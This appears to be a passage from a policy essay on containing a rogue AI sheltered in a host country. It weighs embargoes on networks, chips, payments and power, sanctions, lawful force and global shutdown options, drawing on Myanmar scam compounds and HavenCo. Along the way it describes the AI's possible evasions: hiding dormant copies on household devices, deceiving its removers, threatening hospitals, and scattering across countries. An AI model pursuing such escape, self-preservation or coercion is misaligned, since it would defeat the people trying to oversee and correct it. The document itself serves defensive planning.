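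He still wants that stage finished before anyone restores the networks. An AI that expected containment might have hidden dormant copies on household devices, along with a simple program to restart them once the news suggests the emergency is over. The AI would then return knowing why its last attempt failed. If it was still running in confinement, it could also use the time to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it.

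The alternative is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the incident has already caused almost existential damage, because people would be desperate to have their networks back. He is considering worldwide restrictions, though. Isolating one small country disrupts everyone else much less, and governments have kept up such policies for decades, as the United States has with its embargo on Cuba. Long-term containment is therefore more realistic for an AI in a single haven than for one spread across the world, though the host country's citizens would suffer most from it.

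### What outsiders can withhold

Network links are among the quickest supplies to cut. The neighbouring countries, cable companies and satellite operators that connect the haven would have to agree, which might mean three or four parties for a small state and dozens for a large one, but they could then act within hours. Cutting the links would also disconnect everybody else in the territory, including hospitals, banks and people with relatives abroad. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, its main island relied on limited satellite links for about five weeks.

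Cutting all of the haven's communications would stop the AI from earning money, hiring people or attacking anything outside the haven. A partial cut would achieve much less, because text takes little bandwidth. At the low end of the range worked out earlier, 10,000 H100-equivalents produce 250,000 tokens a second. If each token takes four bytes, all of that output comes to 8 megabits a second, which a good satellite dish can send. The AI would need more bandwidth to download web pages or steal files, and sending out the weights of a large model, perhaps 600 gigabytes, would take about a week at that speed. A partial cut would therefore make it harder for the AI to spread copies of itself, but would hardly affect its ability to give orders.

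Denying a haven new chips requires agreement among the few countries that make them and their manufacturing equipment, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Such an embargo does little harm to ordinary people, who rarely need AI chips, but it takes effect slowly. In 2024 Meta reported about 200 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, a rate of 8 or 9 per cent a year. If every such fault destroyed a chip and none were replaced, a site with 10,000 chips would still have about 6,400 after five years. Technicians could repair some of the faults, though cooling systems and power supplies also wear out. The embargo would therefore stop an AI from growing long before it stopped the AI from running, and smuggled chips could still allow some growth.

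Blocking payments takes days or weeks and depends on banks and the governments that regulate them. It can deprive a whole population of imports and of money from relatives abroad. Some companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in an account whose keys the AI holds. Criminals also switch quickly to new channels when one closes. In May 2025 the messaging service Telegram closed Huione Guarantee, a marketplace where scammers bought money-laundering services, and many of its traders moved to a rival within weeks.

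Developers can withdraw access to their commercial models almost immediately, without asking anyone's permission. Bystanders suffer only if a developer blocks a whole country instead of particular accounts. Losing access could cripple an agent that relies on somebody else's model, but not one that runs on its host's machines.

### The scam compounds in Myanmar

Criminal gangs in eastern Myanmar have already lived through several of these measures. Their compounds, in areas near the Thai border that armed groups control, hold thousands of workers who defraud people online. Many of the workers are prisoners. For years the compounds relied largely on supplies from Thailand. On 5 February 2025 the Thai government cut electricity, internet and fuel to five border areas. It didn't need any other country's consent, and the power went off that morning.

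The cut caused some disruption, and over the following weeks armed groups, also under pressure from China and Thailand, released about 7,000 workers. But the larger compounds switched to diesel generators and put Starlink satellite dishes on their roofs. AFP reported in October that Starlink, which had carried little traffic in Myanmar before February, had been the country's largest internet provider every day from early July to the start of October. New buildings were also going up. The cut also left ordinary residents of the border towns without electricity.

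The gangs' replacement connection lasted until that October, when SpaceX, the American company that owns Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The Myanmar army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and later blew up many of its buildings. More than 1,500 people fled to Thailand, but many gangs reportedly moved to other compounds in the region and carried on.

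The power cut would have been much harder for a large AI to survive. Thailand had been supplying a total of about 20 megawatts to the five areas, while 10,000 H100s need 12.5 megawatts before cooling. Generating 12.5 megawatts would take roughly 80,000 litres of diesel a day, or two to three road tankers, and Thailand had cut off fuel as well. A fraud operation needs only enough electricity for phones, laptops and lights, and it can move its staff by bus. An AI that left its chips behind would have to find more. A small AI on a few servers, however, could have done what the gangs did.

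The case also shows how long it can take to close every route. Thailand could act alone, but the satellite links depended on a private company in another country, and eight months passed between Thailand's cut and the company's. An AI could have used those months to prepare elsewhere.

### The data haven on Sealand

HavenCo, a data-hosting company, failed without being raided or embargoed. Its founders set it up in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime fort about seven miles off the English coast that the Bates family claims as an independent state. They offered to store customers' data beyond the reach of other countries' courts and to ask few questions.

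The legal scholar James Grimmelmann described HavenCo's problems in a 2012 history of the company. HavenCo never got its planned fibre-optic cable, so it depended on a wireless link to the shore and a satellite connection of only 128 kilobits a second. By the same arithmetic as above, the satellite link could have carried the output of about 40 busy AI agents, but sending one large model over it would have taken more than a year. Fuel and staff had to come by sea. HavenCo attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites, because most businesses could get cheaper and better hosting on land.

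HavenCo also fell out with its host, the Bates family of Sealand, who worried about offending other governments and objected to a plan to stream films without the studios' permission. Ryan Lackey, the founder who had run the servers on the fort, left in 2002. The family took over the business, which went offline in 2008. Sealand still exists and sells titles of nobility online.

Britain never had to test Sealand's claim to independence to stop HavenCo. The company's experience suggests that a haven can become useless to its tenant even while its borders are secure, either because the connections are poor or because the host gets nervous. An AI with a rich and determined sponsor would be much better placed than HavenCo, a start-up on a sea fort, but it would have the same problem if its host valued good relations abroad more than it valued the AI.

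### Pressure on the host

Governments that cannot reach the AI may try to make its host remove it by offering trade and technology or imposing sanctions. In the best-known study of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged 34 per cent of 204 attempts at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only a modest change in policy. The political scientist Robert Pape examined an earlier edition and accepted only 5 of its 40 claimed successes. Removing an AI might be a modest demand for a host that merely tolerates it, but a very large one for a ruler who depends on it.

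Sanctions meant to make a government hand over fugitives can succeed or fail. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 to obtain two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, and Libya surrendered them in 1999. It imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 to obtain Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban never gave him up. Even in Libya's case, the surrender took seven years, slightly longer than the 6.6 years the fastest-growing AI in the earlier growth model needed to reach the takeover threshold.

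*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that sanctions, legal liability and even force may stop working once a rogue AI can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy. Such an AI might not care about punishment or weigh losses as a government would. But an AI that needs a host is still open to pressure, because its opponents can threaten the host, which usually does care about its trade, its territory and its leaders' safety.

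### When force would be lawful

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force on one another's territory, except with the approval of the Security Council or in self-defence after an armed attack. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto approval. Some governments claim a further right to act in self-defence against a group inside another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Under this doctrine, a state needs nobody else's agreement to strike. It can act within hours if its forces are in position, but it may kill civilians and start a wider war.

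Many governments reject the doctrine, fearing that powerful states will use it as an excuse to attack weaker ones. In 2012, the American legal scholar Ashley Deeks reviewed how states had acted and found none that clearly said it followed the doctrine out of legal obligation. She suggested limits, including that the victim state should normally ask the host state to deal with the threat, and give it time to respond, before using force.

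Applying the doctrine to an AI would be even harder. The doctrine developed in response to armed groups, and self-defence requires an armed attack or, on a disputed view, an imminent one. An AI that cut power to another country's hospitals might meet that condition, but one that only earned money and bought chips almost certainly would not. Outsiders would therefore have their weakest legal case while the AI is still small and quiet, which is also when it would be easiest to remove.

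In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose rules that would allow earlier action. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and to inspect every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At a third of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about three years to reach the training limit, while 10,000 would take less than two days.

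States could stay out of the coalition, but it would deny them AI chips and the machines that make them. In a post about such states, MIRI adds a ban on importing their AI services, restrictions on citizens of member states who want to help them, and offers of supervised compute if they join. It also notes that chips outside the coalition would gradually break down and become obsolete. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members with credible evidence that anyone was trying to develop superintelligence could impose sanctions and travel bans, appeal to the Security Council and, in extreme cases, carry out narrow cyber or military operations. They would have to try the alternatives first, except in an emergency. They would also have to limit harm to others, explain themselves publicly and stop once the project stopped.

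A separate draft treaty, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a legal basis for such operations. Its Article XII invokes the UN Charter's right of self-defence and extends it to pre-emptive action against both members and non-members. Governments that reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would presumably reject this extension too.

Neither draft is designed for a haven that only keeps an existing AI running. Under MIRI's proposal, a country that sheltered such a model and stayed out of the agreement would face a chip embargo, but not necessarily the stronger measures, which depend on evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training, and that controlling the use of an already dangerous model would require more invasive measures. The proposal would therefore do more to stop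 a sheltered AI from growing than to remove it.

The same researchers admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and that they cannot predict how well it would be enforced. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as useful precedents. But sanctions did not stop North Korea, which *Article I* of If Anyone Builds It lists among four states that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chip embargo might work better, because AI chips come from a far narrower supply chain and owners who want to keep up must replace them regularly.

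### Measures that reach the whole world

If an AI had spread far beyond its haven, measures against one territory would not be enough. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might act alone, quickly and worldwide. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI threatens the survival of the American government and large numbers of people.

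The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse, and nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing sites may be among the better-protected targets. The pulse would probably do more harm to power grids, which people also need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

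Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would still do enormous harm to finance, public safety and industry. Vermeer doubts that the United States could do it alone, since many of the main network operators are foreign and the system has many alternative routes. Disabling the domain name system, the internet's address book, looks more feasible because 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead. None of these methods would destroy the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

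His third option is to release other software against the AI. One type would spread widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another would find and delete the AI's copies. He considers this option more promising, partly because defenders could give the software whole data centres, while the AI would have to steal machines. But nobody has built such tools, and one strong enough to defeat the AI might escape control.

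Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more. An AI in a haven may be easier to stop. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better where responders can identify specific targets, as they could with a large AI in a known haven. Responders would need either the host's permission or the willingness to act without it, so the AI would lose this protection if the host changed its mind.

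### Could an isolated AI do without outside industry?

An embargo would lose most of its force if the AI could make its own chips and electricity and do its own repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems might control enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep increasing their numbers even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, expects it in about 50, and puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

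Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back mainly by poor control software, which better AI could improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious problem. A human hand has fine control and many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is too expensive to use. He recalls a simple delivery robot that worked well six years ago but still hasn't spread everywhere. He expects that once somebody builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, producing hundreds of millions of cheap and reliable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

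They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. That is a reasonable answer for an AI with access to working factories, but an AI in a haven without any would have nothing to practise on, and its opponents would be unlikely to let it use theirs.

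The more useful question is how many people an AI in a haven would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She asks whether AI systems might soon manage with a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions. Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but expects it to take tens of millions of people, because mines, cables and forests are spread around the world and each needs someone on site. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced helpers could make a takeover much easier.

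A host government can offer a population, which solves part of the problem. A country of 30 million might have enough workers, but it would probably lack many of the necessary minerals, machines and specialists. No country today makes advanced chips entirely by itself. Cotra also considers another route, in which a superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines that replace ordinary industry. She does not rule this out, and Lee accepts that it may eventually be possible, but an AI able to do it would be far more capable than the weak fugitive that the argument for power begins with.

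An AI can survive without being fully self-sufficient. But unless Cotra's faster timetable is right, an AI cut off from foreign industry could not grow much beyond its existing stock of chips, while its opponents kept adding to theirs.

### Why the blockade might not come, or might not work

Everything so far assumes that outsiders know where the AI is, but a sheltered AI that does ordinary business through a registered company may look like any other data-centre customer. Even after an attack, officials may not be able to tell whether they face a rogue AI, a criminal gang or a foreign government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response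 to the president. In a real crisis, a wrong diagnosis could lead officials to cut off an innocent country.

Governments may also disagree about what to do. China might refuse to isolate an ally on the basis of American intelligence, and a neighbouring country might be unwilling to give up the income from selling electricity to the haven. Thailand allowed power to be supplied to the scam compounds for years before it cut them off comprehensively. One unwilling neighbour can undo much of an embargo, as China's trade with North Korea has done. Governments can agree most easily after serious harm, which gives the AI another reason to stay quiet.

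Fear of retaliation could also deter governments from cutting off the haven. The host might have nuclear weapons, or the AI might threaten to shut down foreign hospitals and publish stolen secrets if anyone cut its connections. If the AI needed those connections to carry out its threat, governments could easily defeat it by cutting them without warning. But copies already hidden abroad could carry out the threat after the haven was cut off. Generous and colleagues also ask how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and note that nobody is sure what governments would tolerate. That uncertainty may well lead leaders to wait, which would give the AI more time.

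Spreading out is the AI's best protection against a blockade. If it divides its machines equally among sites in ten countries, it loses only a tenth of them if one site is cut off. If opponents have an independent 10 per cent chance each year of finding each site, they will almost certainly not find all ten in the same year. But they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and could learn from it how to look for the rest. Each site also needs a tolerant or careless operator, electricity and spare parts, and the sites need enough network capacity to work together. Large training runs would suffer most, because they work best with thousands of chips close together. A scattered AI would therefore be much harder to eradicate, but would also find it harder to train the better models it needs to catch up.
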